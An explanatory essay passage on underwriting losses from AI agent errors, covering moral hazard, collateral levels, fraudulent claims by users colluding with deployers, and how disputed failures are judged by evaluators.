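Any scheme that pays for errors can make people less careful, a problem insurers call moral hazard. Suppose better testing would cost a deployer $5 per user each year and cut the chance of a $4,000 loss from 0.5% to 0.1%. The testing would save $16 per user in expected losses. But if an underwriter pays for every loss and charges every user the same premium, whichever deployer they use, the deployer gains nothing by testing.

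Collateral restores some of the deployer's incentive to test. With $1,000 at stake, the deployer saves $4 by testing, which is still less than the $5 the test costs. Testing saves more than it costs only when the collateral exceeds $1,250. But if the collateral is too high, honest deployers may refuse to take part, as many did in the simulation. An underwriter can instead charge less for agents with good test results, or require spending limits and approval gates before it offers cover. Cowbell considers how much authority a business gives its agents and how it monitors them.

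Users also have less reason to be careful, and a few will lie. A user could secretly own the deployer, send it $4,000 and report that the agent lost the money. The user would forfeit $1,000 of collateral but collect a $4,000 payout, ending up $3,000 ahead, less the premium. Full collateral would remove the profit, so an underwriter might demand it from any deployer it doesn't know. The underwriter should also confirm with the bank where the money went. The ARS simulation included no dishonest claims and assumed that everyone learned the true outcome of each job.

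Honest people will still disagree about whether an agent failed. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks for a quiet hotel room under $250 and gets one beside a busy street. Software can check the price, but somebody has to decide what "quiet" means. The agreement could define it in advance, for example as a room that doesn't face the road.

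An evaluator who depends on the underwriter for work may reject too many claims, and one chosen by the deployer may approve too many bad jobs. Both sides should agree on the evaluator beforehand and pay them the same fee whatever the result. In ARS the deployer submits the evidence, so the evaluator should get the bank's record directly instead of relying on the deployer's copy. A human review of a $10 job would cost more than the refund, so a scheme could pay small claims automatically and investigate only users or deployers with unusually frequent claims.
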